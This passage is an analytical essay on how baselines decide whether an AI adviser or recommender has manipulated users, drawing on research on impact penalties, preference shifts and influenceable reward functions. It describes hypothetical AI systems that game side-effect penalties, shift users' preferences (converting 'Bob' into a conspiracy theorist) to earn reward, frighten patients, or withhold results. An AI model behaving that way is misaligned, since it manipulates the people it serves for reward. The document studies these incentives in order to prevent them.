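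Refusing a political request can itself give the user information. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the same political request when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. Refusals depended more on whether a request could help people organise than on whether it was for or against the government, and they extended to requests about peaceful rallies supporting the government. A user who asks the same question about two countries can therefore learn something about what the Chinese state finds sensitive.

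However, a single refusal is hard to interpret. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that a model may give the same generic refusal because it lacks the knowledge, because its training makes it withhold what it knows, or because a separate filter removed the answer. Silence can also be accidental. In *IatroBench*, GPT-5.2 returned an empty reply to a third of the questions from doctors, nearly always because it hit a length limit, so a doctor who took the silence for caution about the patient would usually have been wrong.

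*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which examined models' descriptions of political figures in many languages, distinguishes "hard" censorship, where the model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, where it answers but leaves particular things out. The scepticism that Grossman and Milgrom describe works only against hard censorship, because users can see a refusal, just as a buyer can see that a box of apples is unlabelled. Someone reading a fluent biography sees no sign that anything is missing.

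### Why default wordings and options are never neutral

If silence and refusal both affect people, an adviser might fall back on a standard way of giving the facts, but the wording of those facts also affects people. The surgeon, for example, has to choose between "90% survive" and "10% die". The models of disclosure above predict the same response to both, but real patients respond differently. Giving both figures doesn't solve this because one of them has to come first.

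Suppose 60 patients in 100 choose the operation after hearing the survival figure and 40 after hearing the mortality figure (these numbers are made up for illustration). If the mortality wording is the baseline, the survival wording pushes 20 people towards surgery, and if the survival wording is the baseline, the mortality wording pushes 20 away from it. A surgeon who chose the wording for each patient by tossing a coin would get 50 on average, and against that baseline each wording pushes 10 people. These figures don't show which of the three baselines is right.

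Choosing how to present options raises the same problem as choosing wording. An organ-donor form needs a default for people who leave the box blank, and Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that the default greatly affects how many people register, because of inertia and the effort of changing it. They add that even when the effect is beneficial, one could object that it overrides people's autonomy. An AI assistant that books appointments also needs a default for patients who don't reply. It can book the operation unless the patient cancels, or book nothing until the patient asks. Requiring the patient to choose before continuing avoids a default, but some patients will give up at that point, which also has consequences.

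Nudges are small changes in how someone presents a choice that steer people without forcing them. Some defenders of nudges say that because a doctor or a cafeteria manager can't avoid pointing people in some direction, picking the direction on purpose isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and the passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him.

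The example shows that inevitability is not an excuse in itself, but it doesn't prove that deliberate framing is always wrong. Jones is trying to hurt his rival, while the surgeon may be trying to help. Jones could also have stood still and left the bumping to chance, but a surgeon who has read the research can no longer choose a wording innocently, because she knows which decision each one encourages. She could follow a hospital rule, but the hospital would know this too when it wrote the rule. Only a coin flip removes the preference, and about half of the patients would still be pushed each way.

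An AI developer is in the same position as the hospital, but its choice of wording reaches many more people. A standard answer that lists surgery first will bias every conversation in the same direction, whereas the differing habits of a thousand surgeons would partly cancel out.

### When people come to rely on the assistant

Even a carefully specified baseline can change its meaning as people get used to the AI. Suppose that before the adviser arrived, patients could phone a nurse, who managed to tell half of them their test result. Of 100 patients, 30 needed an operation, and 15 of those found out and had it. An honest adviser that reports every result raises the number to 30, so its influence compared with having no adviser is 15 patients in 100.

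Then the clinic closes the phone line, because everyone asks the AI. The AI gives the same honest answers, but without it no patient would now have the operation, so its influence is 30 in 100. More worryingly, the loss of alternatives can make an AI that withholds information look innocent. While the phone line was open, an adviser that replaced it and concealed results from naive patients caused 15 people to miss the right treatment, compared with its absence. With the line closed, the same concealment scores zero, because patients with no adviser would now do just as badly.

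Reliance also changes what people infer from silence. A patient who has learned that the assistant nearly always sends an alert when surgery is needed will put the chance of needing surgery at 0.02 after a day without one, as the table above shows for an adviser with results 95% of the time. If the service was down that day, the real chance is still 0.30, so the patient is falsely reassured. Switching the assistant off therefore affects people who rely on it, and a tester who treats "off" as the neutral condition will mix those effects up with the influence of whatever the assistant would have said.

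### Whoever picks the default settles the verdict

An AI adviser has a result showing that an operation is better than a drug, but when a patient consults it, it replies "ask a doctor". The patient can't get an appointment and takes the drug. We can judge this event against four baselines.

| Baseline | What the patient would have done | Influence of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The AI never speaks | Taken the drug | None |
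| The AI gives everyone this reply | Taken the drug | None |
| The nurse's phone line, before the AI | Had the operation, with a 50% chance | Some |
| The AI reports the result | Had the operation | It changed the treatment |

People who agree on every fact about the conversation can still choose different rows of the table. A developer who wants the system to pass can choose the first row, and a patient's lawyer would choose the last.

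Real evaluations also choose baselines, sometimes in places where few readers would look. In *IatroBench*, one scoring method classed 551 replies as harmful by omission, but a second judge model rated 477 of them (87%) as causing no such harm. Gringras traces the gap to the second judge's scoring rules, which cap the harm score of any refusal that refers the person to usable help. The judge was probably not careless, because two physicians who applied the same rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. The rules in effect treat a referral as an acceptable baseline, so a better judge applying them would have given the same verdicts.

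*Loyal Agents* (2026) trains AI agents to protect the interests of the person they represent by controlling what they disclose, and it explicitly defines the information that person is entitled to keep private. Withholding that information counts as loyalty, but the agent must disclose the rest. The benchmark excludes cases where the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. The agents must also be truthful, and a check of 500 replies from each model suggested that training them to leak less had not led them to mislead more.

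The band is a sensible solution, and it works because somebody else had already decided what immigration officers are owed. This suggests that the choice of default needn't be arbitrary. We think that a doctor who keeps quiet about a test result has wronged the patient, and that a stranger on a train who happens to have seen the result perhaps has not, because the doctor owes the patient the information. We can then defend a baseline by appealing to that duty. But the duty is then what separates manipulation from legitimate influence, and the comparison only measures how far the AI departed from it. People who disagree about what an AI owes its users will therefore disagree about the baseline.

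### What each baseline is still good for

Refusal is most useful as a baseline when the rule for refusing depends only on the topic. Testers can check this without knowing the model's motives by changing one detail of a request and seeing whether the refusal goes away. The experiments with Chinese models do this by changing the country. The paired questions in *IatroBench* change several details at once, so they can show that a model answers laypeople and doctors differently, but not which detail causes the difference. A listener can't learn much from refusals that stay the same across these changes, but such refusals can still do harm, so testers also need a separate score for omission.

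A default wording is a useful baseline if someone writes it down before the AI starts talking to people. A clinic might decide that its adviser will always give both the survival and the mortality figures, in random order. That wouldn't make the wording neutral, but a tester could count how often the adviser departs from it and in which direction, and could easily spot departures that regularly favour the clinic's income. Comparing the AI with its own absence is still the right way to measure how much people depend on it, as long as the tester states whether absence means the time before the AI was introduced or a day when it is down.

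A fixed rule of silence has the strongest case. A tester can apply it without deciding what the patient ought to believe, and can create it with a control group that never interacts with the AI. It also suits topics such as how to vote, which no test result could settle and on which many people would rather an AI didn't try to influence them at all. The harm from silence on these topics is hard to quantify, and a persuasive AI could do a lot of harm.

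A uniform refusal rule also stops people from inferring anything from particular silences. Many clinics forbid receptionists to give test results over the phone. If a receptionist made an exception for good news, every caller who was told to wait for the doctor would know that the news was bad. The rule protects callers only if it covers all of them and they know that it does. An AI that declines to discuss elections has to be just as strict, and the selective refusals above suggest that developers find this difficult. The receptionist's rule is also tolerable only because a doctor calls back later with the results. When an AI adviser is the patient's only source, no one provides the information later, and the same rule leaves 30 people in 100 with the wrong treatment.

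## Comparing with how the person would have changed anyway

Silence is a workable comparison for one conversation, but people use AI systems for months or years, and in that time their wants can change as well as their beliefs. Suppose the patient's illness isn't urgent and they talk to the AI adviser every week for a year. At the start, they would agree to the operation only if they were at least 50% sure they needed it. A year later, 30% is enough. They are still 30% sure, so they now have the operation, although the AI has told them nothing new about their case.

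Whether the AI caused this depends on what the patient would otherwise have been like. Here are four possible comparisons, with invented figures:

| Compared with | How sure the patient would want to be | The AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The patient at the start | 50% | 20 points towards surgery |
| The same year with no adviser | 40% | 10 points towards surgery |
| A year of health articles picked at random | 45% | 15 points towards surgery |
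| A year with a rival company's adviser | 25% | 5 points away from surgery |

A patient considering surgery would change even without an AI adviser, because a year of pain makes surgery less frightening. This natural drift, meaning how someone's preferences or beliefs would have changed without the AI, seems the fairest comparison. But nobody can observe it in a patient who did use the adviser, so researchers need a substitute. One option is a rival system, which is easy to observe and a useful comparison for someone choosing between two products, but it makes any AI look harmless as long as its competitors are worse.

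### Why "no change from the start" fails

Using the starting state as the baseline is easy, since a tester can ask the patient at the beginning and again at the end, but it would mean attributing every change to the AI. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of evidence that preferences change for many other reasons. People's priorities shift as they age, hunger makes them more impatient, and choosing an option tends to make them value it more, especially if they had no strong view beforehand.

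Starting preferences also depend on what someone has already come across. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), an economics paper, argues that people often discover what they like only through experience, and that shops and platforms arrange much of that experience. Someone who has only had two products together can't tell which one they enjoy. Holding their tastes fixed at that point would preserve their lack of experience with each product on its own.

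A worse problem appears when developers train a system to minimise change. Researchers who study side effects, the unwanted changes an AI makes while doing its job, met this problem with simulated robots. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a score of this form:

score = reward for the task − β × distance between the world now and the baseline

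β sets how much side effects matter. In one of their simulated worlds, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the robot only has to walk to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer eating the sushi irreversibly changes that state, so the robot takes the dish off the belt before walking to the goal. An adviser trained to keep patients' preferences as they were would have the same reason to interfere, for example by steering a patient away from friends who were glad they had the operation.

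### Doing nothing from the start, or doing nothing from now on

One fix is to compare the world with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, which researchers call the inaction baseline. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But in another of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline and the robot loses points for it at every step. The robot therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

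An AI adviser could do something similar to a person. Suppose it earned a reward when a patient had an operation they needed, then received a penalty every week because the patient was less afraid of hospitals than they would have been without the adviser. It could avoid further penalties by making the patient afraid of hospitals again.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid this with a version of the stepwise inaction baseline, which is how the world would be if the robot had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing. The robot receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. They also compare how the world would unfold after the robot's action with how it would unfold if the robot did nothing. Otherwise a robot that put a vase on the belt would receive no penalty when the vase broke two steps later.

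But sometimes we want a robot to undo what it did. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to close it. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when an AI is driving a car on a motorway. And in a world where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, every action leads to an outcome very different from that of inaction, so the robot either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. Human preferences may be a bit like that, since a chance remark can change what someone wants.

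A recent experiment suggests that the choice between the "never had it" and "switch it off now" baselines matters for real people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Those who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their political priorities and their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Moving the other way had no comparable effect.

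Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed. A company that tests its algorithm by switching it off for existing users could find almost no influence, because the algorithm's earlier effects on those users would remain. The experiment detected changes in people's opinions on particular issues, but not in which party they identified with.

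### An all-seeing user and a random feed

In a 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues tried to give companies a way to calculate natural drift before releasing a new recommender. They list "safe shifts", changes in preference that they more or less trust, and flag anything far from them, without trying to define harmful changes.

Carroll and colleagues' ideal safe shift is how someone's tastes would develop if that person could see and take in everything on the platform and chose freely. A recommender influences people partly by deciding which small selection they see, and this ideal user wouldn't depend on anyone's selection. Since no such user exists, Carroll and colleagues approximate having no recommender with one that picks items at random. Its users still see only a few items at a time, but the recommender isn't choosing the items for their effect.

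The next step is to measure how far a recommender's users end up from there. At each moment a user's preferences give every item a value, and the distance is

distance = sum over steps of (value of the chosen item to the user as they are − value of the same item to the user as they would have been)

If x is the item the user picks, u their preferences under the recommender, and s their preferences under the safe shift, each step adds the average of x·u − x·s. For example, if a user values a political clip at 8 after a month with the recommender but would have valued it at 3 after a month of random items, that clip adds 5.

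This distance measures how much engagement the recommender gains from having changed the user, which can differ from how much the user has changed. For example, the distance would stay the same if the recommender also changed the user's view of something they never picked. It can even be negative if the chosen items would have suited the user better without the recommender's influence.

For training, Carroll and colleagues penalise two distances, one from the user's starting preferences and one from the preferences a random recommender would produce. The terms rearrange into a simpler goal:

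training score = value to the user now + a × value to the user at the start + b × value to the user after random items

In the experiments, a and b are both 1, which is equivalent to subtracting a third of each distance from engagement. The recommender then does best by showing things that all three versions of the user would enjoy. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system to keep people's preferences fixed, but they include the starting preferences to hedge between imperfect standards.

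### What a simulation can show

Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. These users all began with similar tastes and tended to drift towards preferences that would be easier to satisfy, given what they expected the recommender to show them. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 recorded sequences of 10 steps each to predict how preferences would develop under recommenders not yet deployed.

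They compared short-horizon recommenders, which consider only the immediate response, with long-horizon ones, which also count later engagement. These are the results when the recommenders trained on the simulated users directly:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value to the user at the start | Value to the user after random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
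| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing its users' tastes so much that, judged by their original tastes, what they were watching had slightly negative value. The penalties raised its summed score from 6.33 to 16.05 but cut engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-horizon recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though it might not be for a company that depends on engagement.

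The 16.05 isn't independent evidence that users were better off, because the penalised training optimised the same sum that the researchers then measured. Kasirzadeh and Evans had already simulated a recommender that learned to change its users. Carroll and colleagues show in their simulation that penalties based on a baseline can remove much of the incentive to do this. They deliberately built a setting in which changing users increases the recommender's reward, and they say that not every real setting will be like it.

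A real developer would also have to rely on the learned model of users, since the true one is unknown. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model to score the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, it got 8.91 instead of 6.33. The learned model therefore overestimated this recommender, though it still ranked it below the penalised one. The simulated users also couldn't leave. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who use a platform less to control how far their opinions drift, which would reduce what a manipulative recommender could gain.

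The simulation can't test whether random items are a good stand-in for no influence. Even in the simulation, the random recommender's users drifted towards a different region from the one the other recommenders favoured. On a real platform, a random feed reflects whatever people upload, so if most posts about diets are advertisements, most of the diet posts it shows will be advertisements.

### Which feed counts as doing nothing?

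Social media researchers have the same problem with "algorithmic amplification", which roughly means how much more often people see something because of a platform's algorithm. The lecture *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) points out that the concept presupposes a baseline. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, worry that the word is appearing in proposed laws although its meaning isn't always clear. Suppose 30% of the posts in someone's feed are political. The algorithm has amplified politics by 50% if the baseline is a chronological feed with 20% political posts, amplified it by 200% if the baseline is a random sample with 10%, and reduced it by 25% if the baseline is a rival platform's feed with 40%.

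The usual baseline is the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) still measures X's algorithm against the chronological feed.

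But chronological feeds have biases too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed as random exposure to the accounts a user follows, so each account's visibility is proportional to how much it posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) notes that Twitter's chronological timeline was vulnerable to a kind of spam that its engagement-based timeline was not. The X experiment adds another complication, because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed.

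Some auditors choose other baselines. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares what left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts on X see with what politically balanced accounts see. This detects differences in how the algorithm treats people, but not a bias it applies to everyone. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) reports its results against two baseline rates and marks the range between them, which at least lets readers see how much the results depend on the baseline.

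The platform's existing recommender would be the most convenient baseline, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that it may show users too little of some things they would like. If a user's interest in celebrity news grows after a new system shows more of it, a comparison with the old system can't tell us whether the new system created that taste or uncovered it.

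### When the AI can change who judges it

Even a perfect baseline would show only that the AI had changed someone, not whether the change was bad. The person may judge the change differently before and after it happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this disagreement.

The standard model for training an AI by reward consists of the possible states of the world, the AI's actions, rules for how actions change the world, and one reward function that scores each step. "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" introduces the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which has a different reward function for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state can include preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another, and the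 same action can get different scores depending on which state's reward function is used.

Carroll and colleagues then define influence with the help of a baseline:

- The inaction policy always does nothing.
- The natural reward evolution is the probability of each possible sequence of reward functions when the AI follows the inaction policy.
- A policy influences the person's reward function if it makes any of these probabilities different.
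- A training goal creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that goal influences the reward function.

This kind of incentive is broader than Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive, because changing people's preferences doesn't have to help the AI achieve its goal. For example, suppose an AI is trained only to behave as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happened to change people's preferences, the training goal would create an incentive for influence under this definition, even though the change wouldn't help the AI behave more randomly.

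In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives the AI a score of 10 for doing nothing and −100 for showing the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives it −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing them. Bob starts as his ordinary self, and the AI tries to maximise the total score, where each step is scored by Bob as he is at that step.

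| Steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 100 |

An AI that plans at least three steps ahead therefore converts Bob and keeps him converted, since the loss occurs once and the gain repeats. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two versions of a person and a change that can't be reversed. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI trained on a long enough horizon has an incentive to cause the change.

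A short horizon isn't always safer. In another example, users enjoy clickbait at first but later become disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

Someone could defend what the AI does to Bob by arguing that, if the scores are right, he ends up more satisfied, and that if his ordinary self had minded more, he would have given a score lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the scores of two different selves are on the same scale. The adjustments would also never end, because if ordinary Bob could lower his score to prevent the conversion, conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his to bring it back.

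### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight training goals, which differ in whose scores count. The table gives the results for Bob and for Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement, and he would be unhappy if he pursued it.

| Training goal | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
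|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any influence on their preferences forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
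| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable for the AI to push Derek into poetry, though they accept that readers may disagree. An AI with the natural shifts goal would still do so, because the goal uses the preferences Derek would have without the AI, and he would go on wanting to be a poet. The initial reward goal has a different fault. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, an AI with that goal would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind.

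Final reward gives the AI the most freedom, since it can shape the preferences by which it will be judged, and with Bob it can do this in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this goal, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. They compare real-time reward with training recommenders for long-term engagement.

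Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD. It calls a policy "unambiguously desirable" if every possible version of the person would give it at least as high a total as inaction. Among these policies, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This is attractive because nobody has to decide which version of the person is right. Carroll and colleagues see ParetoUD as a generalisation of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, under which the person should think the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

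Inaction always passes this test because it is as good as itself, and Bob's case shows why it is often the only option that passes. Over ten steps, ordinary Bob gives inaction a total of 100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories even once, the total falls to 9 × 10 − 100 = −10. Ordinary Bob therefore vetoes everything except inaction, however much his conspiracy-theorist self would gain. In the medical example, a version of the patient who would rather not know the test result could veto an honest adviser.

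Unanimity doesn't guarantee that the influence is benign, either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks less water than he means to, and the AI can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD permits a moderate amount of this influence.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge a woman called Diana to exercise or leave her on the sofa. When she is tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These scores are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions change her in the same way, but many people who object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. A training goal that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so if those people are right, it must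 get one wrong. Using natural drift as the baseline doesn't help, since without the AI neither person would change, and Bob would stay ordinary and Diana tired.

One response is that the model leaves out whatever makes the difference. A good candidate is meta-preferences, which are what people want their own preferences to be. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, mention people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they didn't. They also discuss preferences people have about how their preferences form. Someone might be glad to end up enjoying exercise, but not if subliminal messages were the cause.

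We can treat Diana and Bob differently if she would like to be someone who enjoys exercise and he would hate to be a conspiracy theorist. Similarly, the patient who became less afraid of surgery might have seen the fear as an obstacle and be grateful to lose it, or might have seen it as good sense. Carroll and colleagues agree that extending their model to let people score changes in their own reward functions may help.

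But meta-preferences can change too. Once converted, Bob may be glad that he is a conspiracy theorist, and an AI could gain by making him glad. So a tester still has to decide whether to count the meta-preferences from before the change or after it. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, and that people often settle such conflicts differently depending on how someone presents the issue.

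### An allowance for influence

Kanwal and Tran build directly on this work. They expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in many real cases, and they think AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so they propose limiting the influence instead. In their framework an AI pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints. For example, it mustn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and the person should still endorse how things went when they look back at the end. The constraint that uses a baseline is a budget:

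total influence = sum over steps of the distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and their expected preferences under the baseline policy

The total has to stay below one limit and each step below another, so the AI can't use its whole allowance in one step. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the setting. It might be minimal intervention in some cases, but a human tutor in education. Maths software that gets a child to enjoy maths has a large influence compared with no teaching, but may have almost none compared with a good tutor.

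The formula compares only averages, so it can miss some influence. If an AI decides at random whether to push someone to the left or to the right, by the same distance each way, the measured influence is zero because the person's expected preferences don't move. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition would count this as influence because it compares all the probabilities. Kanwal and Tran also leave the limits, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline to later research, and they report no experiments.

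They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough when someone's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. Without the AI, a patient becoming dependent on painkillers would want more of them next year. An adviser that helped the patient want fewer would use up some of its allowance, while one that did nothing would use none.

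## Comparing with what an informed person would choose

For a patient becoming dependent on painkillers, most people would compare the AI's effect not with silence or natural drift but with what the patient would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had a fair chance to think. That gives

influence = share of patients whose choice differs from the one they would have made with full disclosure

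Measured against full disclosure, the honest adviser again scores 0, while silence and the adviser who favours operations both score 30. This baseline therefore gives a positive score to withholding information but not to honest advice. It works this well only because there is one fact to disclose and every patient understands it.

### Which facts are relevant?

Suppose that instead of one conclusive test there are six independent findings. Three favour the operation, each doubling the odds that it is better, and three favour the drug, each halving those odds. The patient starts with a belief of 0.3 that the operation is better, takes what they hear at face value, and has the operation if their belief reaches 0.5.

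| What the patient hears | Belief that the operation is better | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| All six findings | 0.30 | Drug |
| One finding for the operation | 0.46 | Drug |
| All six except one finding for the drug | 0.46 | Drug |
| Two findings for the operation | 0.63 | Operation |
| All three findings for the operation | 0.77 | Operation |

We might call a finding relevant if hearing it alone would change the patient's choice, or if leaving it out of a full account would. None of the six findings is relevant by either test, but an adviser can still get this patient to have the operation by reporting only two true findings.

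A tester could instead judge the whole selection, and allow any that leads the person to the same choice they would make after seeing all six findings. The adviser could then save time by reporting one finding for each side. But the tester needs all the information the AI has, which is feasible with six findings but probably not with a large language model.

Even a baseline of everything the AI knows isn't enough if the AI influences what it finds out. The prosecutor in the Bayesian persuasion example hides nothing, so his influence measured against that baseline is zero, even though his choice of investigation steers the judge. An AI adviser that orders medical tests could steer patients the same way. To catch this, the baseline has to include facts that the AI could easily have discovered, and someone has to decide how hard it should have looked.

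### True statements that mislead

The full-information baseline accounts well for selective truth-telling. Someone who hears only about recent plane crashes may stay at home, when they would probably have flown if they had also heard how many flights landed safely. The crash stories changed their choice even though every one was true. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a seller who emphasises that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. It also describes an airline ticket advertised at "just $199" that costs $299 with fees. A buyer willing to pay $350 would have bought the ticket anyway, so the advertisement influenced only people who would have refused to pay $299.

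This baseline is less useful for order and emphasis. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti et al., 2023) cites a 2014 experiment in which changing the order of the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, and many participants didn't notice. Since everyone could read the same results, the tester has to pick one order as neutral, and there are more than 10³² to choose from. Averaging over random orders would avoid picking one, but a search engine that put the most accurate pages first would then count as influencing people.

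Bermúdez and colleagues also describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who were about to stop work, such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings". The message is true, and the driver could have worked it out. But it makes stopping feel like a loss, and might work just as well on a driver who already knew every relevant fact.

### Real patients and ideal ones

"A fair chance to think" could mean the thinking that real people do, or perfect reasoning. Suppose the honest adviser reports every result, but 10 of the 30 patients who need the operation misunderstand and take the drug. The adviser's influence score is 0 if the baseline is what these patients do when they have the facts and some time, but 10 if it is what they would do if they reasoned perfectly. An AI trained to reduce the second score would be rewarded for getting those 10 patients to have the operation, whether or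 not they understood why.

An ideal reasoner may also want different things from the real person. If the patient had to stay awake during the operation, a perfectly calm version of them would agree, but the real patient would panic on the table. The all-seeing user in the recommender studies raises the same problem, since someone who could take in everything on a platform might enjoy things that bore everyone else.

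One fix is to ask what the ideal version would advise the real patient to do. The ideal version knows about the panic, so it recommends the drug. But this advice depends on how it weighs a few bad hours against years of better health, and perfect reasoning doesn't settle that.

### Steering someone to the right choice

Suppose the test shows that a patient needs the operation. The adviser doesn't mention the result and instead describes deaths from the illness in such detail that the frightened patient agrees to surgery. The patient would also have agreed with full information, so the adviser scores zero. If it frightens only the 30 patients who need the operation, and they would all have agreed once informed, it scores zero over the whole clinic.

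Many people would still call this manipulation. Sunstein thinks a doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk, and that this might be good, but that we should decide whether something is manipulation before deciding whether it is wrong. A practical objection is that a patient who had seen the result might have said they care for a disabled husband and can't spend six weeks recovering. The frightened patient never gets to weigh that against the result.

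A defender of the baseline can reply that it already accounts for the husband. If the patient would have refused the operation for his sake, then the informed choice is the drug, and the adviser doesn't score zero. The adviser scores zero only when they get the patient's informed choice right, and then the patient has lost only a say in how they reached it. The defender can even grant that this is manipulation and still say that a developer should worry first about people who end up with choices they wouldn't have made.

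I find this reply convincing as a way to rank damage, but not as a rule for training. Nobody can observe what the frightened patient would have chosen, so the developer would have to estimate it. An AI trained against this estimate would learn that frightening people carries no penalty whenever the estimate favours surgery, even when the estimate is wrong.

### Better off without it

A related approach asks whether the AI's action harmed the person. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, the "better off without it" test mentioned earlier. Their formula for the harm done by an action is

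harm = average of max(0, value under the default action − value that actually resulted)

The default action is the comparison the tester chooses, such as giving no treatment. The average is over what might have happened to the same person under the default, given what did happen to them. Because of the "max", a gain for one patient can't cancel a loss for another.

Richens and colleagues explain why this matters with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Treatment 1 kills no one, but half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves more patients who would have died, 0.4 of all patients against 0.3, so the net gain is 0.3 for both.

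The same calculation separates the three advisers. Here are the numbers per 100 patients:

| Policy | Benefit compared with silence | Harm compared with silence | Harm compared with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Reports every result | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours operations | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The adviser who favours operations looked harmless on average, but counting patient by patient shows that it helps 30 people and harms another 30.

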